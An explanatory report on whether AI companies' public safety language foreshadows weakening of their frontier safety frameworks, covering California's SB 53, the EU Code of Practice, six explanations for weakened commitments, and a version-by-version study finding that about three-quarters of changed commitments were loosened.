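# Leading indicators of weakening safety commitments in AI companies

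## What is a safety commitment, and when has it weakened?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set out how they will test a new model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. The companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them from time to time, tightening some promises and loosening others. Regulators, researchers and customers would like some warning before a company loosens a promise. They might find it in the company's other statements, such as an executive's remarks, a reworded web page or a new mission statement, but nobody appears to have tested directly whether those statements change first.

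### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one.

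Most frameworks are built from if-then rules with three parts: a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous; an evaluation, which tests whether a model has that ability; and a consequence, which is what the company must do if it does. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, for example, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model, and must keep the model under suitable security during development. Evaluations can take several forms. To test an earlier model for similar dangers, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology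 questions.

Five frameworks matter most in what follows:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** pairs each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards.
- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
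- **Meta's Frontier AI Framework** starts from catastrophic scenarios and rates how far a model would uniquely enable them.
- **xAI's Risk Management Framework** relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmark scores.

These descriptions follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025. All of the companies except OpenAI have issued newer ones since.

The promises in these documents differ in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces individual promises from one framework version to the next, defines a commitment as a statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Both statements count under this definition. Present-tense descriptions,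 such as "we test every model before release", belong at the strong end because readers of a policy document take them as standing promises.

### Where a company speaks about safety, and how firmly

A company talks about safety in interviews, web pages, its mission statement, its framework and legal filings, listed here roughly from least to most binding. Below, "public safety language" means all of these except the framework.

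An executive in an interview may be thinking aloud, and can say something different next month without anyone's approval. Several people have usually reviewed a web page before it is published, but the company can edit it overnight, and the only trace may be a copy in the Internet Archive. Mission statements change less often, and a company that has written its mission into its corporate charter must formally amend the charter to change it. Even then, a sentence about benefiting humanity sets no test or deadline, so it is hard to show that anyone has broken it.

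Companies used to risk little more than their reputation if they broke their frameworks, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary. California is an exception. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a company that fails to do so, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

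A filing with a court or securities regulator ranks as the firmest of the five types of text because a false statement there can bring legal liability. But that liability depends on whether the statement was true when the company made it. A filing can accurately describe a risk without committing the company to any future conduct.

SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with no exemption for informal ones such as remarks in interviews. Catastrophic risk broadly means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban does exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an executive who only sounds less worried than last year has probably said nothing false.

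### Looser language, a weakened rule and a breach

Suppose a company's safety framework says, "We will have outside experts test every new model before release." The chief executive then tells an interviewer that outside testing has become slow and that competitors skip it. This is looser language, but the framework has not changed, and the company is still committed to outside testing.

Now suppose the company issues a new version that reads "We may invite outside experts to test new models." This is a weakening, which means a change that makes the text less binding on the company. Deleting the sentence would also be a weakening. If the company instead keeps the original sentence but releases a model that no outsider has tested, that is a breach. "Erosion" means either a weakening or a breach.

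Looser language, weakened commitments and breaches leave different evidence. Looser language leaves a recording or an archived page, and a weakened commitment leaves two versions that anyone can compare. A breach is a matter of conduct, so outsiders may learn about it late or never. The three can also occur in different orders. For example, a company might breach a commitment first and later rewrite it to match what it already does.

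Under California law, a large developer can be penalized for breaching a commitment but may weaken one if it publishes and justifies the change. A developer that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to revise it first. This is an inference from how the statute works, and it would need evidence from actual cases to be reliable.

Zhu treats a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, what the company discloses, or what consequence follows. In the invented sentence, writing "every new flagship model" would narrow the scope, and replacing "outside experts" with "our safety team" would change who acts. If a company promises to test for several dangers, "including" cyberattacks, then dropping cyberattacks from the list is a material change. If the list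 began with "for example", dropping them is not material, because the items only illustrated the promise. When one edit tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened. This biases the count somewhat towards weakening, but it prevents a new promise from cancelling out a lost one.

A weaker commitment is not necessarily worse for safety, because some rules are badly designed. A threshold might rest on a quiz that a person with a search engine could pass, so it flags harmless models and takes time from the people who should be examining dangerous ones. Removing it would bind the company less but might improve safety. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and developers have learned a good deal about testing since 2023. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a bad rule or backing away from a good one,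 since it can describe either as learning from experience.

A change in a commitment's text doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice, either. A company can delete a promise of outside testing and still invite the same testers. It can also do less without changing the text. For example, OpenAI uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" and judges for itself what is sufficient, so it could come to accept weaker evidence without any edit that comparing versions would reveal.

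### What the law requires when a framework changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It may redact both to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The statute does not define "material modification", so the company is the first to judge whether its own edit triggers the duty. The statute also does not require the company to list what it changed, so a general explanation of why the framework needed revising could satisfy the wording.

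The European rules require more detail but make less of it public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to include a changelog with every framework update, with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the framework has changed. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of its receiving the required internal approvals. They must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the risks have become unacceptable. The reassessment considers separately whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including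 any instances where it did not.

The public may see little of this, because signatories need only publish a summarised framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signing the Code is also voluntary. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to it while Meta had refused, citing "legal uncertainties" (*The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by some other route. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

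There is no sign that either revision duty has changed since 2025. The history note in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists only the original enactment, and a California State Assembly committee analysis online in July 2026 describes the framework duty in its original terms. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that California enacted another AI bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, so anyone relying on the 30-day rule after that date should check the current code. In Europe, the copy of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* had the same changelog wording in late August 2026.

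Both duties apply only after a company has made its decision, so neither gives the public advance notice of a weakening. They also make a weakening harder to date. A California developer could change its framework on the first of the month and publish the change on the thirtieth. Anyone working from the publication date would then mistake an executive's softer remark on the fifteenth for an early warning of a change the company had already made.

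### What makes a signal a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a signal that regularly appears before the event it is used to predict, and the interval between the two is the lead time. A coincident indicator appears at the same time as the event, and a lagging indicator appears afterwards. When a company revises its framework, the announcement published with the new version is a coincident indicator, and an interview defending the change a week later is a lagging one. A leading indicator would have to appear earlier, while the old rule was still in force.

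One correctly timed case proves very little. Some people collect boxes to clear out an attic, and a signal that no event follows within the stated period is a false alarm. The boxes also say less on a street of student houses where nearly everyone leaves in June, because a passer-by could predict the moves without looking into any hallway. That background frequency is the base rate, and a useful signal has to beat it:

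P(weakening within 12 months | signal) > P(weakening within 12 months)

The left side is the chance of a weakening in the year after a signal, and the right side is the chance in any year, with or without a signal. Suppose researchers find 20 cases of softened language, and a weakening follows within a year in 12 of them, or 60 per cent. If companies weaken a commitment in 60 per cent of all years anyway, the softened language doesn't help predict a weakening.

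To test whether softer language precedes weaker commitments, a researcher has to decide what counts as softened language before looking at what happened next. Executives talk about safety so often that anyone who works backwards from a known weakening will find a remark that seems to foreshadow it. The search also has to include periods when language softened but no weakening followed, and weakenings that came without softer language beforehand. Both the remarks and the weakenings need dates that don't depend on what someone remembered later.

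The event needs a narrow definition as well. In each of the twelve framework revisions that Zhu traced, the company weakened, removed or moved out of the framework at least one commitment. A prediction that the next revision would loosen something would therefore have been right every time, without any evidence from interviews. A fair test would use a more specific event, such as a company dropping its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. METR found that commitment in eight of the twelve frameworks in December 2025.

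## Why might a company's language change before its rules do?

Whether softer language comes first depends on why the company is loosening the rule. A company that finds a rule too burdensome may argue against it publicly before dropping it, whereas a company whose staff have gradually stopped following a rule may have nothing to announce. There are at least six explanations for a weakening, and each implies a different order of events. Most of these orders are inferences from how each mechanism works, because few of the sources predict timing.

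### Competitive pressure

A safety commitment requires little of a company while its models are far below the commitment's thresholds. When a model gets close, the company must build expensive safeguards or delay a release. Competitors without the same commitment don't have to do either.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher revisits their reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. They argue that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers expect a return and will not tolerate a commitment that gets in the way. Even a company that starts out focused on safety therefore has to act like a profit maximizer,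 or it loses the resources it needs to keep up. Hermle and Leicht wrote before SB 53, but their argument still applies because the statute lets a developer rewrite its framework.

Competition explains why a company would drop a burdensome rule, but it is less clear whether anyone outside would hear about it beforehand. Leaders have a reason to speak early if a sudden change would anger employees, customers or officials who relied on the rule, but doing so also gives critics time to organise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", but a remark like this is a warning only if it comes before the change.

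Pressure can also act earlier, when a company decides what its test results mean. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy and led the work on its 2026 replacement, which he had pushed for internally for about a year. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this incentive among the company's justifications for the new version.

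If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a company's language might first soften in how its technical reports describe ambiguous results, which an observer who followed only interviews would miss. Anthropic (2026) provides some evidence against this, reporting that when the company could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it took the cautious view and applied the stricter safeguards. But Anthropic also describes the safeguards it has applied so far as affordable, and says that those for higher thresholds might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Its caution so far is therefore weak evidence of how a company would interpret an unclear result if the required safeguards were expensive.

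### Normalization of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because the seals might fail in the cold. Managers at the company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

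The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought the Challenger launch was a case of managers knowingly breaking the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But she found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch and followed it consistently. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a shuttle returned, so they would work out what had gone wrong, apply a fix such as heat-resistant putty, and approve the next flight. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about the cold, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. In her 1996 book on the launch, Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes normal.

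Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that four mechanisms from research on such failures are all at work in AI companies. One is production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof. NASA once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 the people who objected had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal when an AI company treats a safety test mainly as a possible delay to a release. Another is false assurance from prior success. If a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, staff take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next, more capable model.

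Structural secrecy occurs when the way an organisation divides its work keeps safety information from decision-makers. Independent oversight also erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are in a similar position because they write their own frameworks, run the evaluations and enforce the results.

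Under normalization, a company's practice changes before its written rules do. For example, a company's framework might promise four weeks of testing before each release. One model gets three weeks because the deadline is tight, and nothing goes wrong. The next gets two. A year later someone updates the framework to say "a suitable period of testing", which by then accurately describes what the company does. The staff may have believed throughout that they took safety seriously, so their interviews would show no sign of the change. The early sign was the three-week test, which breached the four-week commitment.

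So far, little direct evidence supports this theory about AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure, and that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster. AI developers employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers in public, more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness helps little if the organisation's structure stays the same, but concede that this is difficult to verify.

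### Decoupling

The organisation theorists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described decoupling, in which organisations separate the formal structure they show to outsiders from the work they do. A hospital might publish a detailed complaints procedure to satisfy inspectors while its wards handle complaints however they can. Similarly, an AI developer can keep giving speeches about catastrophic risk while it loosens its rules, because the speeches and the rules satisfy different people. An observer waiting for the tone to cool would then miss the change. The company's safety language might even become warmer before a weakening if it was promoting a new safety programme at the time.

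Zhu points out that decoupling also predicts that unfavourable changes will be less visible than favourable ones, which matches Zhu's finding that companies disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings. This can happen without anyone lying. Zhu suggests that the people who write a company's account of a revision may champion its new measures, and so have more to say about them.

It is less clear whether the safety framework is also part of the display, as formal rules are in the original theory. If it is, a company could keep a strict framework alongside its warm speeches and quietly breach it, and comparing versions of the text would not reveal the breach. SB 53 makes this riskier than revising the framework, because it penalizes breaches but allows revisions.

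### Structural secrecy

Structural secrecy is one of the mechanisms behind normalization, but it could also cause a company to leave changes out of its announcements without anyone trying to hide them. In Vaughan's account of NASA, as summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US health agency's patient-safety site, knowledge had dispersed into silos. The same could happen when a company revises a long policy document. Suppose the security team shortens one section, the biology team rewrites another, and a lawyer changes "will" to "aims to" in several places. The communications office then writes the announcement from a list of themes and omits much of what changed.

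Omissions of this kind should be patchy, since they depend on who wrote the announcement and what that person knew. As Zhu notes, specialisation gives a company no reason to overlook weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. The imbalance Zhu found therefore suggests that structural secrecy is not the whole explanation. Zhu does think structural secrecy explains another common pattern, in which a company says that a type of commitment has changed without identifying the individual commitments.

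Structural secrecy implies no regular order between changes in a company's language and changes in its rules. An executive who has not seen the edited section cannot soften her language in anticipation of it, and she might even keep citing a promise after the company has deleted it. An outsider would struggle to tell whether she was misinformed or the company was decoupling its words from its rules.

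### Learning

Sometimes the rule was a bad one. Anthropic gives this as part of the reason for its 2026 revision. It had expected its capability thresholds to be fairly easy to apply, but found that they were not. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

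If a company is learning, testers and outside researchers, as well as executives, should criticize a particular defect before the company writes a new rule to repair it. The repair is the most informative part. A company that complains about an ambiguous threshold acts on that complaint if it then writes a clearer test, whereas removing the consequence of crossing the threshold leaves the threshold just as ambiguous.

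Karnofsky's account suggests a defence of removing the consequence. If a severe consequence pushes staff to declare that a model is below the threshold, a milder one might lead to more honest assessments. We would then expect later risk assessments to include dangers that staff would have played down in earlier ones, although this would be hard to distinguish from the effect of models becoming more dangerous.

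Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from normalization across many revisions. Revisions that come from learning should come after new safety information and should qualify or strengthen capability thresholds. Those that come from normalization should come after competitive events, make procedures more permissive, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to competitors.

This test cannot distinguish normalization from ordinary competitive pressure, because both predict that revisions will follow competitive events. The release of a powerful new model also often brings safety information and competitive pressure in the same week. Researchers would need many revisions to separate their effects, and Zhu's study traced only twelve.

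### Legal exposure

Once a law makes a company's promise enforceable, its lawyers have a reason to cut the promise back to what the company is sure it can deliver. Gallagher describes something close to this at Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law did not cover.

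Zhu notes that the compliance document also goes beyond SB 53's requirements by promising a changelog. Publishing a second document does not weaken the first, but it does show which commitments a company would rather not be bound by.

If companies soften their language because of legal exposure, those covered by the same law should revise their texts in the months between its passage and the date it takes effect, while those outside its scope should not. The wording of web pages and official statements should become more cautious at about the same time as that of the frameworks, since the same lawyers are likely to review them. Softer language would then be a coincident indicator, and the legislative calendar would give earlier warning.

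### Telling the explanations apart

A company can have several reasons for one revision. Anthropic's were unclear test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements too demanding for one company to meet alone, which reflect both learning and competitive pressure. Either can lead a company to criticise a rule before changing it, so the order of events doesn't show which was responsible. The content of the criticism might, because a complaint about competitors suggests pressure and a complaint about a faulty test suggests learning. But a company under pressure can also find fault with its tests, so the new rule is better evidence than the complaint.

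| Explanation | Predicted order of events | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | A competitor gains ground or a model nears a threshold; leaders criticise the cost of the rule; the company weakens it | Companies weaken costly rules just as often when they face no close competitor |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff depart from the rule in small steps and see no harm; the company later rewrites the text to match | Staff follow the rule in full until the day it changes |
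| Decoupling | Rules or conduct loosen while public safety language stays warm | Public safety language regularly cools before the rules loosen |
| Structural secrecy | No regular order; announcements miss strengthenings and weakenings equally often | Announcements miss weakenings more often than strengthenings |
| Learning | Testers or researchers identify a defect; the company acknowledges it; the new version repairs it | The new version drops the rule's consequence and leaves the defect in place |
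| Legal exposure | A legislature makes promises enforceable; companies trim their frameworks and official statements before the law takes effect | Companies outside the law's scope trim their promises at the same time and to the same degree |

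## How are changes in written commitments measured, and which way do they run?

Testing any of these explanations requires a record of which commitments changed and whether they became stronger or weaker. Most assessments of safety frameworks do not provide this record because they grade a single version. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, published a commitment-by-commitment comparison of successive versions. About three-quarters of the existing commitments that changed became weaker. This figure excludes new commitments, and language models did much of the coding behind it.

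### Collecting the versions

Zhu gathered 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. Only seven companies had issued more than one labelled version. Anthropic had nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver had two each.

These versions form 19 consecutive pairs, and Zhu traced twelve of them. Five of the other seven are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu was mainly studying undisclosed changes, which these revisions didn't contain, but they could still have weakened or strengthened commitments. As a check, Zhu traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, and found four weakened commitments, one new one and 56 that had not materially changed. The 75 per cent figure doesn't include that revision.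 Zhu did not trace the remaining two pairs, Google DeepMind's first revision and an early Anthropic one, and the figure omits them too.

Checking only for new version numbers misses some edits. Companies replaced nine files without changing the version label, mostly for trivial reasons such as a misspelled surname. But by late March 2025 Meta had replaced its version 1.1, under the same label, with a file that no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones.

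### Coding a commitment

The coder first lists the commitments in the older version. A sentence qualifies only if the company is its subject. Conditional promises count, but definitions and reports of past tests do not. The twelve pairs of versions produced 710 entries. A promise that lasts through several revisions appears once for each revision.

The coder then looks for the passage in the newer version that deals with the same subject, even if the company has moved or reworded it, and records one of six outcomes:

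- **Retained:** the commitment has not materially changed.
- **Strengthened:** it binds the company more.
- **Weakened:** it binds the company less.
- **Removed:** it has no counterpart in the newer version.
- **Relocated:** it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
- **Added:** it appears in the newer version and has no counterpart in the older one.

A change is material if it alters any of the six features listed earlier, such as the commitment's scope or the strength of its wording. To judge the strength of the wording, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

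1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a practice described in the present tense
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Replacing "will" with "aim to" is a material change, but replacing "must" with "will" is not, because "must" and "will" are on the same rung of the ladder. Zhu decided against using the ladder alone because most of the material changes in the corpus altered something else, such as a promise's scope.

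One worked example in Zhu's coding guide comes from Google DeepMind. The older text reads, "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming." In the newer text, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, and red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Both passages are about updating safety cases, so the coder treats them as the same commitment. The verb has dropped from the first rung to the third. The newer passage also makes updates conditional on being judged necessary, without specifying who decides, and omits the earlier reference to red-teaming. These changes all give the company more freedom, so the coder records the outcome as "weakened".

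Even this simple example requires some judgement. The subject of the older sentence is the safety case rather than the company, so a literal coder would exclude it. Zhu includes it, presumably because only the company could update the safety case.

Another Google DeepMind change is harder to classify. The company had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu codes this as weakened because the company removed the number. But under Zhu's rules, dropping an illustration introduced by "e.g." is not material. The better argument for Zhu's coding is that the company also removed the dates, so readers no longer know which years to compare against.

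### Checking changes against the company's account

For every material change, the coder asks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. A change is "announced" if the account identifies it and its direction. It is "partly announced" if the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it changed. For instance, when Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve, it described the change in its changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence". A change is "silent" if the account doesn't refer to it at all.

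The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its framework between the Beta version and version 2. In its changelog, it announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is (10 + 14) / 42, or 0.57. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 10 / 42, or 0.24.

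One of the 18 announced changes lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. One of the ten unannounced changes concerns outside access. In the Beta version, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access", but version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. The changelog's twelve items don't include this change.

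Across the eight revisions with a published account of the changes, the strict rate was 64 per cent and the lenient rate was 30 per cent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so it has no rate and does not raise the average.

Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu found that the strict rate tended to be lower when a company listed more separate items, with a rank correlation of −0.58. The correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only eight revisions.

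### Which way the changes run

Zhu counts weakened, removed and relocated commitments together, and "loosened" below covers all three.

| Revision | Newer version | Changed commitments that the company loosened | New commitments | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 of 57 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 of 60 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
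| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 of 32 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 of 23 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 of 16 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 of 24 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 of 13 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 of 15 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
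| xAI first draft to second draft | February 2025 | 1 of 1 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI second draft to August version | August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI August to December version | December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI December to June version | June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 10 | no account | no account |

Companies loosened 230 of the 306 existing commitments that they changed, or 75 per cent. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent whichever company is left out.

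The older versions in the twelve pairs contained 536 commitments. The companies loosened 43 per cent of them, strengthened 14 per cent and left 43 per cent materially unchanged. About three-quarters of the commitments that changed were therefore loosened.

In nine of the twelve revisions, most of the changed commitments became looser. One of the nine, xAI's revision of its first draft, came ten days after that draft and changed only one commitment. The exceptions are Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's most recent one and another xAI revision, which changed only four commitments.

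Companies have repeatedly replaced numerical thresholds with more general wording. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind it, rose at least fourfold. It dropped that rule and now issues risk reports every three to six months. xAI used to accept a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, but now applies a more general test of whether the risk is acceptable.

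The xAI threshold was lenient, since a model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of cases would have met it. But outsiders could check the figure, which they can't do with a word such as "acceptable".

The count also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's less frequent discussions count as one weakened commitment, and so does Meta's policy change from not releasing models at its "high" risk level externally to releasing them with safeguards. If a company strengthened ten minor rules and dropped its promise to halt development, the count would show mostly strengthening.

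### New commitments

The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the share of loosened commitments to 48 per cent (230 of 479 material changes).

That alternative probably errs in the opposite direction, because it counts a new sentence saying that a company "may" consult outside experts as a new commitment, although the sentence requires nothing. Meta's revision alone contributed 57 of the 173. Zhu also notes that the count for Naver is too high, because its 2024 framework is publicly available only as an English summary page. Some promises that look new may already have been in the full text.

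The 48 per cent figure indicates roughly whether frameworks as a whole are growing or shrinking. The 75 per cent figure shows what happens when a company changes a promise it has already made, which is more useful to someone who relies on that promise. For example, a regulator counting on a company to halt development in an emergency gains little if the company drops that promise and adds one about publishing reports.

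### Whether companies announce weakenings less often

Under the strict rate, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the commitments they loosened and 52 per cent of those they strengthened. A gap this large would be unlikely if disclosure did not depend on the direction of the change (Zhu's test, p = 0.022). Under the lenient rate, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent, with no sign of a real difference (p = 0.74). Companies seem about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but they are more likely to mention a weakening vaguely, without saying that the promise has become weaker.

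Even the strict result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The test treats every change as independent, but dozens of changes come from the same revision and the same announcement. For that reason, Zhu rejects this kind of test as the main evidence when comparing types of account. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions with an account, but several of those comparisons rest on very few strengthened commitments, only two in OpenAI's case. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the rates were 77 per cent for loosened commitments and 75 per cent (three out of four) for strengthened ones.

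This weakens the case for decoupling, which predicts that companies will say less about unfavourable changes. Zhu's data fit that prediction only if a vague mention is counted as no mention.

### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and making one correction. Next, Claude coded all 710 entries again in three separate runs. The codes from at least one run differed from Zhu's on 249 entries, so Zhu re-examined those, had Claude code them once more without seeing the earlier codes, and settled the remaining differences.

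Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.92 for the commitment's outcome, such as weakened or retained. It was about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced".

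The evidence on the direction of change is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether companies announced the changes. After Zhu's own re-examination and final checks, the share of loosened commitments fell only from 77 to 75 per cent, and the strict silent rate from 67 to 64 per cent. But the lenient silent rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, because many changes first counted as silent were reclassified as partly announced.

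No human other than Zhu coded the documents independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. Models from the same family may misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement shows that they apply the rules consistently, but not that a lawyer or safety engineer would reach the same result. Zhu also already had a hypothesis about the answer when writing the rules and settling the disputes. On the sample of 50, the two other models coded 78 and 77 per cent of changed commitments as looser, compared with 85 per cent under Zhu's codes. This suggests Zhu may lean slightly towards finding weakenings, but not enough to reverse the result.

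Another concern is that Claude, an Anthropic model, helped to judge Anthropic's commitments against those of its competitors. Any bias in Anthropic's favour was not large enough to make the company look good. Anthropic loosened 88 per cent of the commitments it changed in the two revisions traced, compared with 67 per cent for the other companies together.

Some results also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company deletes, without saying so, a passage promising to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, a coder could record one silent change or three. When Zhu counted each affected section of a framework once, however many promises in it had changed, the strict silent rate fell from 64 to 49 per cent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 per cent. Zhu did not repeat this check for the 75 per cent figure. Counting commitments that moved in both directions as weakened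 has a smaller effect. Without those mixed cases, the share of loosened commitments is 70 per cent.

### Scoring whole frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so frameworks could improve considerably without inventing new practices.

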